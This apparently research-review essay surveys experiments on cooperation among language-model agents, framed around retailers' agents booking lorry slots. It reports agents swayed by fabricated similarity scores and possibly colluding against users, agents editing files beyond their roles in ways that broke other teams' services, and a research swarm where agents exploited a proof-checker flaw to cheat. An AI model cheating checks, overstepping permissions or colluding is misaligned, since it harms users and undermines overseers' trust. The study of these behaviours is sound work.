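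Labels can also reduce cooperation, even among agents that share a goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) grouped 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models. In one game, the agents had to agree on a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, they had to vote members out until only a few remained. Each group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained by supporting its own family.

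Yet when agents could see model-family labels, their votes clustered by label. This happened in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family labels, and in none of the 12 without labels. The clusters followed the displayed label even when it was false, and colour names had the same effect. On average, visible labels reduced the success rate from 96% to 81% and increased the number of rounds by 30%. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents and keeping them in the operator's records, which the haulier could easily do.

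Both experiments divided the agents into groups, so they are weak evidence about the effect of giving all agents the same group name. If all the haulier's customers belonged to a single cooperative, at least none of them would be outsiders to the others. But members might still treat a firm that joined later, or shipped only occasionally, as an outsider.

### The claim that two agents think alike

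A claim of similarity could influence even an agent that cares only about its own principal. Suppose a retailer's agent believes there is a probability *q* that the rival's agent will make the same choice, and that the rival will otherwise hoard. Booking modestly then earns 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 3*q* on average, while hoarding earns 3, so booking modestly looks better once *q* exceeds 1/3. If the agent instead assumes that the rival will make the opposite choice with probability 1 − *q*, hoarding earns 3*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 7*q* on average, and booking modestly looks better only once *q* exceeds 0.8.

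This reasoning is controversial. Under evidential decision theory, an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theory considers only the effects of the choice. On that view, the agent should hoard however similar the two are, because booking modestly doesn't cause the rival to do the same.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The scores ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, with ten decisions collected at each level. With no mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When told a similarity score, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

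Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly argued from their own payoff and rarely showed concern for the players' joint welfare, which suggests that fellow feeling had little influence on their choices. As the score rose, they more often argued that similar players will choose alike.

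Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formal model. It assumes that when one agent changes its strategy, each of the others makes the same change with probability *b*. At *b* = 0, this gives the usual Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing alone. At *b* = 1, the agents are exact copies and settle on whatever common strategy is best for all of them. In between, each player's equilibrium payoff can fall short of what the best common strategy would give by at most

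*R*(1 − *b*^(*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of players and *R* is the gap between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. With *b* = 0.9, the possible shortfall is 10% of *R* for two players but 86% for twenty, so the guarantee is nearly worthless to a haulier with a few dozen customers. The models also found it much harder to cooperate in a game with more than two players.

A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it helps predict the other player's choice. Kundu and colleagues tested whether five models make this distinction by telling them that the score came from one of ten sources, which ranged from moral dilemmas and personality tests to dice rolls and coin tosses. The source made little difference, and Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Google's Gemma 4 recognised the dice and coins as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated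 when a random score reached 100%.

Models can also misjudge how similar they are to each other. The researchers showed each model another model's answers and reasoning on a set of questions, but not its own answers, and asked how alike the two models were. On most question sets, both the ratings and the measured agreement were high. But the models clearly overestimated their similarity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which their answers often differed. When the players received the measured agreement for that set, they almost always defected and averaged a payoff of 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When they received their own inflated ratings instead, they averaged 1.62, because both players had made the same mistake.

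If only one agent believes the two are similar, that agent loses. A rival's agent could announce that an audit found the two agents 95% alike, and then hoard. An agent that believed the claim would earn 2 while the rival earned 10. Appeals to identity are easy to use and to abuse because they take only a sentence, without payments or retraining, and many models don't check whether the sentence means anything. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could manipulate deployed agents, and that agents that really are similar might collude against their users or third parties. A retailer should tell its agent to disregard claims of likeness that it can't verify, particularly when they come from the other party.

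### Offices and what they leave out

An office with a list of duties gives an agent more definite instructions than a personality or a group name does, but the agent may attend only to the listed duties. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents each ran an electricity service with a surplus by day and a shortage by night, and drew on a shared reserve. Each was told to keep its own service running, and none was told to preserve the reserve. The paper describes the result as self-defeating overuse. This is consistent with agents neglecting what their office doesn't mention, though it doesn't show that a duty to preserve the reserve would have saved it.

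Who holds a role also matters. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) compared elected leaders, appointed leaders and no leaders among agents that shared a resource. Groups that elected a leader's policy did best on welfare and survival. But the election winners were most often agents that aimed to maximise the group's reward, so some of the benefit may have come from who held the role rather than from the role itself.

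An assigned role can also give an agent formal powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a simulation in which one agent has the right to take everything left in a shared pool. That right adds a new move to the game, so it belongs with mechanism design rather than social context. A steward's role counts as social context only if the steward can remind others of the rules but not cancel their bookings.

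The most detailed evidence on how to write a role comes from *The Helpful Agent Problem*. It shows that agents can cooperate too readily, by doing each other favours that their roles don't call for. Two agents worked in the same software repository, each with its own files and tasks. One needed a change to a file that the other owned, and was supposed to request it from an administrator, who approved only changes that would not break other teams' services. After two practice tasks, the administrator stopped responding. The file's owner could still make the change itself, but it had no instruction to help and gained nothing by doing so.

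Favours were common anyway. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did them in 67% to 70% of tasks, depending on the practice tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did them in about 29%, with DeepSeek and Gemini models in between. In a second benchmark based on real repositories, Claude did the most favours, in 89% of tasks. Half of the tasks in the first benchmark were traps, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service although a safe alternative existed. On those tasks, between 25% and 75% of the favours by the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models broke that service, compared with at most 1.4% of Claude's.

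The researchers then varied the instructions and setting for GPT-6 Luna, running each version 20 times. The last column shows how often the agent that needed the change completed its task.

| Version | Tasks with a favour | Tasks with a direct request to the owner | Requester's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 86% | 42.5% | 86% |
| Ask only the administrator | 61% | 0% | 61% |
| Make only changes your own task needs | 0% | 25.5% | 0% |
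| Both rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No shared message channel | 20% | 38% | 20% |

The rule about whom to ask ended direct requests and made favours rarer, but the owners could still see the requests to the administrator in the shared channel, and they volunteered the changes in 61% of tasks. The share of trap favours that did harm stayed at about 44%. The rule restricted only the agent that needed help, so the agent that could edit the file was still free to do so.

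The other rule restricted the owner by forbidding agents to make, approve or agree to any change that their own task didn't need, even if a colleague asked. Favours stopped altogether, although colleagues still asked for them in about a quarter of tasks.

But under the extra rule, no requester completed its task while the administrator was silent. In a separate comparison, the administrator stayed available throughout, and agents did no favours even without the extra rule. Requesters succeeded in 93% of tasks, compared with 54% when the administrator was available only for practice. A limit on helping works best when agents have a proper way to get help.

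Less drastic measures reduced the harm without ending the favours. In runs made up entirely of traps, telling agents after each task which absent teams' tests had failed cut the share of favours that were harmful from 44% to between 21% and 26%, and favours became slightly more frequent. A points penalty for harm lowered the share to 24%, but it changed the payoffs.

A role therefore needs to state what its holder may not do, and the prohibition has to apply to whoever can do the damage. The role "You are the steward of the lorry slots" leaves an agent free to release reserved slots to any colleague who asks. A better version would forbid the agent from booking more than its firm's forecast and from reserving or releasing slots for another firm, and would tell it to send all other requests to the haulier.

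An agent is less certain to obey such a rule in a social dilemma. In the favour experiments, the owner gave up nothing by declining to edit its own file for its colleague. But a purchasing agent that refrains from hoarding gives up 5 when its rival also refrains, so the drop to 0% may not carry over.

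## Do sanctions and reputations hold agents to a norm?

Competition can reward agents for conduct that harms everyone else. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives the example of marketing agents that post misleading material. People often deal with such conduct by punishing the offender, but someone has to make the effort to do it.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven agents play a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, which it could keep or contribute to a common project. The game multiplied the total contributed by 1.6 and split it equally among all seven, so each token returned only about 0.23 to the agent that contributed it. If all seven contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one agent keeps its tokens while the other six contribute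 everything, it ends with 47.4 and the others with 27.4 each. Compared with full contribution, the free-rider gains 15.4 tokens and each of the others loses 4.6.

Now suppose members can spend one token to take three from somebody else. It takes six tokens to wipe out the free-rider's gain. A member who spent all six would end the round with 21.4 tokens, barely more than if nobody had contributed. If the free-rider then reforms, every other member gains 4.6 tokens a round, including those who spent nothing on punishment. This creates the second-order free-rider problem, in which each member would like somebody else to do the punishing and, if they all wait, nobody does it.

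One solution is to punish the members who don't punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Robert Axelrod, who in 1986 called a norm about enforcing other norms a metanorm. If a member saves one token by not punishing and then loses three for it, punishing becomes the better choice. But somebody also has to punish those who let the non-punishers off, and so on. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled "moralists", who cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't cooperate or doesn't punish when they should. Once everybody is a moralist, nobody offends, so nobody has to punish. But the same arrangement can enforce a useless or harmful norm equally well, as their paper's title indicates: *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

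A sanction can steer agents by lowering their payoffs or by signalling what their group expects. A payoff maximiser responds only to the lower payoff.

### Choosing a group that can punish

In an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents chose before each of 15 rounds whether to join a group whose members could punish and reward one another or a group without sanctions. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens to spend on punishments and rewards and kept whatever they didn't spend, which alone may have attracted some agents. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't track a particular offender across rounds.

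In the table, an agent is a free-rider in any round where it contributed five tokens or fewer. The first row comes from the experiment with people that the researchers based their design on.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | near 0% in the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
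| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, all contributed less than the four conventional models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because all the reasoning models came from one company, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini were each run only once. Medium-effort o3-mini also had no free-riders and mostly contributed the same middling amount whatever happened.

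Llama and o1-mini reacted to sanctions in opposite ways. Groups of Llama agents started by contributing moderate amounts and soon contributed nearly everything. They punished about six times for every hundred times they rewarded, and in some of their explanations they recommended rewarding all members equally. Equal rewards leave every agent's payoff unchanged because each agent receives as much as it gives. To the extent that Llama agents followed this plan, their rewards could only have worked as signals.

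One o1-mini agent, by contrast, began in the group with sanctions and contributed 10 tokens. Other members punished it, and it ended the round about 10.7 tokens down. In the second round it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, and it later cited the punishment as a reason to stay away. The punishment came without an explanation, so the agent lost tokens but got little information about why, and it avoided further punishment by leaving. The shippers' association would have the same problem with any customer that could book its lorry slots without being a member.

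In two further tests, Llama's average contribution was 18.8 when a punishment token took one token from its target instead of three, and 18.5 when punishing cost three tokens instead of one. Llama's cooperation therefore didn't depend on the exact size of the penalty. But the threat of punishment may still have mattered, because even with the weaker penalty, six members spending three tokens each could take away more than a free-rider gains. GPT-4o sorted the reasons agents wrote for their contributions and found arguments about cooperation in 91.5% of those from the cooperative models and a wish to avoid punishment in 13.5%. These figures also support the explanation based on signals, although the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its choice.

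The researchers also rewrote the game as a "community project" in which "community members" made investments and chose between an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group. Llama behaved as before. In o1-mini's one run with this wording, the free-rider share was 45.7%, compared with 69.3% in the original runs, although it chose the group with sanctions no more often. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that the wording did not significantly alter the core behaviour. A 24-point drop is hard to dismiss, but one run is not enough to show that the wording caused it. In another single run, o1-mini contributed less after the researchers made contributing more worthwhile, so any one of these results is weak evidence.

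All these runs date from early 2025, and later evidence doesn't support a simple contrast between reasoning and conventional models. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in single-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning, so a newer conventional model may not cooperate as much as Llama did. In the next experiment, a reasoning model sustained cooperation longest.

### When penalties decide which conduct spreads

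*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* put agents in charge of a shared fish stock that regrows after each harvest. The agents could give up some of their own resources to punish one another, see how well their peers were doing, and propose and vote on a group rule to guide the next round. A run ended when the stock collapsed, the first agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

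When the fish grew back quickly, groups running on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while groups running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. When the fish grew back slowly, smaller models soon ruined the stock, whether their initial instructions were altruistic or selfish.

The researchers then removed the vote, the information about successful peers, or both, for three of the models. Groups with neither survived 16.2 rounds on average, and groups that could only learn from successful peers survived 17.6. Learning from peers probably helped little because agents that overfish do well at first, so their peers copy them. Groups that could only vote survived 27.1 rounds, and 38.2 if they had started out selfish. But the benefit of voting depended on the model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the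 other two models' groups averaged 32.3.

Agreeing on a rule evidently helped, but the experiment can't show whether the rule needed punishment behind it. The vote set both how much agents should fish and whom they should punish, and agents could punish in every version. A separate simulation switched punishment off after 15 rounds, and cooperation then collapsed faster. But the agents in that simulation followed numerical rules that made them respond to penalties and gave them no way to respond to disapproval.

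The diner's dilemma study by Warnakulasuriya and colleagues has a similar limitation. Groups of four agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal at the others' expense. The prompt assigned each of eight agents one of four strategies:

- a moralist orders the cheap meal and punishes both defectors and non-punishers;
- a cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes only defectors;
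- an easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes;
- a reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until somebody punishes it, then cooperates for good.

After each meal, an agent compared its score with that of another agent chosen at random. It then adopted the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the other agent's score minus its own. An agent that was 3 points behind would switch 95% of the time.

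The researchers ran ten meals for each of two populations with different starting mixes, under three punishment settings. When the prompt gave no figures for what the punisher and target lost, leaving that to the model, reluctant cooperators took over both populations. When the punisher lost 1 point and the target 3, the reluctant cooperators' share shrank in both, and moralists took over one population completely. When the target lost 6 points, moralists ended up sharing that population with cooperator-punishers but quickly took over the other.

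Warnakulasuriya and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and with one run for each combination, the difference between a penalty of 3 and one of 6 could easily be luck. A larger problem is that strategies spread according to a formula that used only scores, so scolding that did not lower the target's score could not have helped the punishers' strategies spread. The model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, always chose its meals in line with its assigned strategy, which shows that it could follow an instruction to punish. This does not show whether it would give up points to punish without being told to.

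### Criticism that costs nothing

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which criticism was the only sanction. A GPT-4 agent, instructed to be a good citizen, joined a farming community as a newcomer. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which fruit everybody should harvest. The other villagers followed fixed programs and criticised anyone who harvested the wrong fruit by their standards. The agent had to find out which chieftain, if any, the villagers obeyed.

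Sarkar and colleagues gave some newcomers an extra component called the normative module. Before the newcomer acts, the module estimates whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. A learning rule then gives more weight to chieftains whose judgments match the community's. If a haulier's terms conflicted with the association's rules, a retailer's agent could use the same method to learn which to follow, by observing which breaches other customers complain about.

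In the first test, the villagers ignored the only chieftain, who called for apples. The newcomer with the module still often picked apples when one villager was present, but almost stopped when there were five. A newcomer without the module kept picking many apples even though everybody around it criticised this. In the second test, all the villagers followed one of several chieftains. The newcomer with the module obeyed that chieftain at least 90% of the time, while the one without it often failed to, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

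Criticism can steer an agent without any fine, but GPT-4 needed help to learn from it. Newer models may not need that help, and each setting had only three trials. The experiment is also a weak test of restraint, because the newcomer gained nothing by picking the wrong fruit. Sarkar and colleagues told the agents that the community does better when everybody harvests the same crop, but they didn't build that benefit into the game. In their theory, a sanction works only if the agent loses more from it than it gains by defecting, and a complaint by itself takes nothing away from the agent.

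None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of the social signal from that of the penalty. A test could use four versions of the lorry game. In the first, hoarding has no consequences. In the second, the other customers post a complaint that nobody acts on. In the third, the haulier deducts 6 from the hoarder without comment, which makes restraint the better choice. The fourth combines the complaint with the deduction. If complaints alone reduced hoarding, the agents would be responding to the signal. The complaints must not hint at later retaliation, because a payoff maximiser would treat a hint as a forecast of penalties.

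In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, the nearest existing comparison, telling agents which absent teams' tests had failed reduced harmful favours about as much as a points penalty did. But that message identified dangerous changes without expressing disapproval, and the agents had nothing to gain from the harm. A hoarding agent already knows how hoarding affects its rival, so a similar message would give it no new information.

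### How to judge somebody who refuses to help

Reputation offers a cheaper way to punish an offender than paying to hurt it. Others stop cooperating with it, which saves them money in the short run. But an observer who sees only the refusal may mistake the punisher for another offender. A reputation system therefore needs a norm for judging people that takes into account whom they refused to cooperate with.

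Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested which norms of this kind language models apply. They wrote 43,200 short cases in which a donor either helps a recipient or refuses, and asked 21 models to call the donor good or bad. Each case also specified whether the model already considered the recipient good or bad.

When the recipient had a good reputation, every model except the old Llama 2 7B generally rated helping as good and refusing as bad. Their ratings differed when the recipient had a bad reputation. Theorists distinguish four norms for these cases, and Pires and colleagues calculated how much cooperation each would sustain in a simulated population whose members agree on everyone's reputation. The last column shows the results, from 0 (no cooperation) to 1 (full cooperation).

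| Norm | Donor who helps a bad recipient | Donor who refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Image scoring brings back the second-order problem, because a donor who refuses to help an offender damages its own reputation. Stern judging goes furthest in the other direction by counting that refusal as good and helping an offender as bad, much as moralists punish those who don't punish defectors.

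Most models' judgments fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer and larger models within a family tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Two models leaned towards shunning, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Nearly all the models also judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested. The story around the decision made a larger difference. Two retailers that behaved identically could therefore end up with different reputations.

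The best norm also depends on whether observers share their opinions. Among the models compared, Llama 3.3's norm produced the most cooperation when the simulated population shared its opinions, but almost none when each member kept a private record. Strict norms are fragile with private records because observers disagree. If one firm thinks a retailer is a hoarder and refuses to hold back for it, a second firm that thinks well of the retailer will condemn the first, and the disagreement spreads. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation but held up much better with private records because it ignores the recipient's reputation. A haulier that publishes one record for all its customers can therefore use a stricter norm than firms that each keep their own.

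Pires and colleagues also tried to shift the models' judgments with four added instructions, two of which stated a goal. The first told the model that its judgments influence others and that it should maximise cooperation, and it moved every model shown towards image scoring. The second asked whether the judgment rewarded cooperation and discouraged defection, and it made every model shown harsher on those who refused to help.

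The other two instructions had unpredictable effects. Asking the models to imagine being the donor made the judgements of Microsoft's Phi-4 more forgiving but moved those of Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning. When asked what would happen if everybody judged by the same rule, Llama 3.1 8B called every donor bad, including those who had helped good recipients.

Even the consistent instructions have a drawback. Asking for maximum cooperation can produce image scoring, which the researchers calculate yields less cooperation than simple standing when reputations are public.

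The prompt changes only the models' judgments, but reputation in this simulation still works through payoffs. The simulated agents copy whichever strategy earns the most, and a bad reputation matters to them only because others then stop helping them. The models never had to decide whether to help anyone, so the study doesn't show how a language agent would act after getting a bad reputation.

### Agents that objected without being asked

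In most of these experiments, the researchers either gave agents a way to punish or programmed them to criticise. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026, shows what agents did without an assigned enforcer. According to Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had a public message board, private messages, a shared library of finished proofs and a channel for reporting concerns. Their instructions prohibited cheating.

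One agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and other agents learned of it through the library and private messages. Constantin's *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026) reports that 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter blew the whistle. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the objectors audited suspicious proofs, warned their peers, staged boycotts, lodged formal complaints and proposed repairs to the checker. No human prompted them to do this.

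These agents took on work that everybody would be expected to leave to others, given the second-order problem. They may have objected partly because sending a message took little effort and nobody could fine them for it. They may also have had something to gain, since they were competing for a limited number of problems and each fake proof used one up.

The objections did not stop the cheating. The technology site tbreak attributes this to a lack of enforcement tools, since the objectors could complain but couldn't block a fake proof or exclude the agent that submitted it. The complaints seem to have failed because they carried no penalty, but there was no comparison group in which they did. It is also unclear how many more agents would have cheated if nobody had objected.

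DeepMind's researchers recommend giving such groups graduated sanctions and a say in their own rules, both of which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom emphasised in her work on communities that manage shared resources. Graduated sanctions start mild and become harsher if the offender persists. The haulier might respond to a first complaint about hoarding with a warning and to a third with a worse place in the queue. An agent can then learn the norm from the early warnings, and the later penalties give a payoff maximiser a reason to follow it. The researchers also want agents to have communication channels that people monitor, arguing that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones.

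All 100 agents ran on the same model and worked on a task set by the same researchers. A retailer's agent, by contrast, would help its firm by reporting a rival's hoarding but not by reporting the firm's own. An association that relied on such reports would have to check them, since a competitor could lose its place in the queue over a false complaint.

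## How do conventions form and spread among agents?

Suppose two retailers' agents want to swap lorry slots, and each has to state the size of its load. They could use either pallets or metres of lorry floor equally well, but if they use different units, the swap goes wrong and both firms lose. This is a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by matching. Hoarding, by contrast, is a cooperation problem, because it arises in a social dilemma.

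As in the stag hunt, a convention about units sustains itself once enough agents follow it. Suppose each agent gains 100 points from a matched swap and loses 50 from a mismatched one. If a share *x* of the other agents uses pallets, an agent averages 150*x* − 50 points by using pallets and 100 − 150*x* by using metres, so pallets are better once *x* exceeds one half. When everybody uses pallets, an agent that switches to metres is 150 points worse off per swap, and nobody has to punish it. By contrast, the temptation to hoard grows as restraint spreads, because an agent gains 1 by hoarding against a rival that hoards and 5 against one that books modestly.

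### A name that nobody chose

The payoffs in the swap example come from the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, had language agents play it in groups of 24. Each step works as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
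2. Each reads the rules, a list of ten letters in random order and a record of its own last five rounds, including what its partners chose.
3. Each picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't, and both add the result to their records.

Every group settled on a single letter, even though the prompt describes a two-player game without mentioning a group, and no agent earns anything for group-wide agreement. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 did so within about 15 population rounds, each consisting of as many pairings as there are agents. Groups running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

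Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked several models whether the game was against one player or a population, and every answer was one player. For a game with one partner, models recommend repeating whatever letter first succeeds. If agents in a group had followed that advice rigidly, different pairs would have settled on different letters.

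The agents' simplest habit can't explain the agreement either. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. If they had looked only at the latest round and followed this habit perfectly, each mismatched pair would have swapped letters, and the number of agents using each letter would never have changed. Earlier rounds must therefore have affected their choices too. Training may still have taught the models how to coordinate, but that makes little difference to a haulier as long as its customers' agents can coordinate too.

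### Preferences that appear only in groups

Although all the letters were equally good, some won much more often than others. In the version with the letters Q and M, single agents with no history chose each about half the time. Yet all 40 Llama 3 groups and all 40 Llama 3.1 groups settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. (The result for Claude was weaker. Its groups chose the favoured letter in 26 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.)

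The bias comes from how agents respond to their histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences give M a small lead by the third round. Agents then encounter M more often in successful rounds and use it more. Testing a single agent with no history would not reveal this effect.

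Testing a small group can mislead too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups, which took far less computation than running the models. In general, the same word won more reliably in larger groups. With one pair of words, GPT-4o groups settled on their favoured word in 63% of runs when they were small and 100% when they were large. With another pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more leaned towards the other. On two of the eleven pairs, large Llama groups never settled on a word. A haulier that tested its booking system with five customers might therefore see a different convention from the one that emerges among fifty.

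### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a settled convention could be overturned. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added committed agents that always used the other. The table shows the smallest share of committed agents that converted the rest.

| Model | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
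|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 13% | 2% |

The threshold for Llama 3.1 is 0% because its groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside pressure. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models give 10% to 40%. The thresholds for language agents are rough, because each comes from at most ten runs and the Llama 3 tests used a larger group with a shorter memory.

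A fifth of a group can convert the rest because agents respond to the few partners they have met recently. This can happen even though, by the arithmetic above, switching raises an agent's payoff only once more than half have switched. Imagine a large group in which each ordinary agent uses whatever letter most of its last five partners used. If 21% of the group is committed to the new letter, about 7% of ordinary agents will have met mostly committed partners, and they switch. The new letter's share is now about 26%, so more agents meet mostly partners who use it, and the switching continues until everybody uses it. In this simplified model, it is enough for about one agent in six to be committed.

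How easily committed agents can overturn a convention also depends on who talks to whom. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same recorded probabilities to simulate 10,000 agents that could interact only with their neighbours in a network. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. The number needed varied widely, from a few dozen or fewer for some Llama conventions to nearly the whole population in other cases.

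All of these studies used groups running on a single model, in most cases one from 2024. Different models often favour different words, and none of the studies tested a mixed group, such as one retailer's agent running on Claude and another's on GPT.

### Generosity over ten generations

Agents can also pass on behavior that requires a sacrifice, though this needs more support than choosing a letter does. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested this with the Donor Game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round the program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. An agent that gives 5 of its 10 units keeps 5, and its partner gains 10. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but an agent keeps more in the short run by free-riding.

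No two agents meet twice, so only a third agent can repay a gift. This is possible because donors see how much the recipient gave when it was last a donor, and to whom. They also see how that earlier recipient had behaved, going back up to three steps. A donor can therefore tell a stingy agent from one that refused to help a stingy agent.

Strategies spread from one generation of agents to the next. Each agent writes a strategy before play begins. After twelve rounds, the six richest of the twelve agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The game runs for ten generations. Since wealth decides who survives, this process will eliminate generous agents unless agents withhold gifts from those who don't give.

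In the version that Vallinder and Hughes (2025) presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, each of three models played five times against copies of itself. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no overall trend, and GPT-4o became less cooperative in every run. The charts of average final resources run up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Claude agents gave more from the start, and the more generous among them were more likely to survive. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude groups used this to cooperate even more, but the other two models' groups gained nothing.

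This is an early result, and its ranking of models shouldn't guide anyone's choice today. Claude's five runs varied a lot, which suggests that the first generation's strategies had a lasting influence. Vallinder and Hughes also acknowledge a problem with the design. New agents rewrite the survivors' strategies instead of copying them, so a model that tends to make any strategy a little kinder would show rising cooperation even if survival were random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a comparison group without selection to separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting.

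Later work with newer models found a different ranking. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a different game and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models, although the company's older GPT-4o had come last in the Donor Game. The paper takes this as a sign that a model's generation matters as well as its maker. But it also cites a study of hundreds of agents in which newer models made outcomes for the group worse, so there is no simple trend towards cooperation.

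### One trained agent among untrained ones

In the Donor Game, a behaviour spreads when the agents that practise it survive. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether behaviour can also spread by argument, using the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, team members take turns to recommend a move and give reasons, then decide by majority vote. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for more, which makes betrayal more tempting.

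Researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on arguments for cooperation that a larger model had produced. They then put one of these trained "seed" agents in a team with four copies of the original model. In stories that the seed had not seen in training, the team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. A team of five seeds reached 95.6%.

Most of the effect came from the reasons the seed gave. When it announced its vote without giving any, cooperation reached only 38%. Training the model on general reasoning problems instead didn't help either, as a whole team of such agents cooperated in just 31% of rounds.

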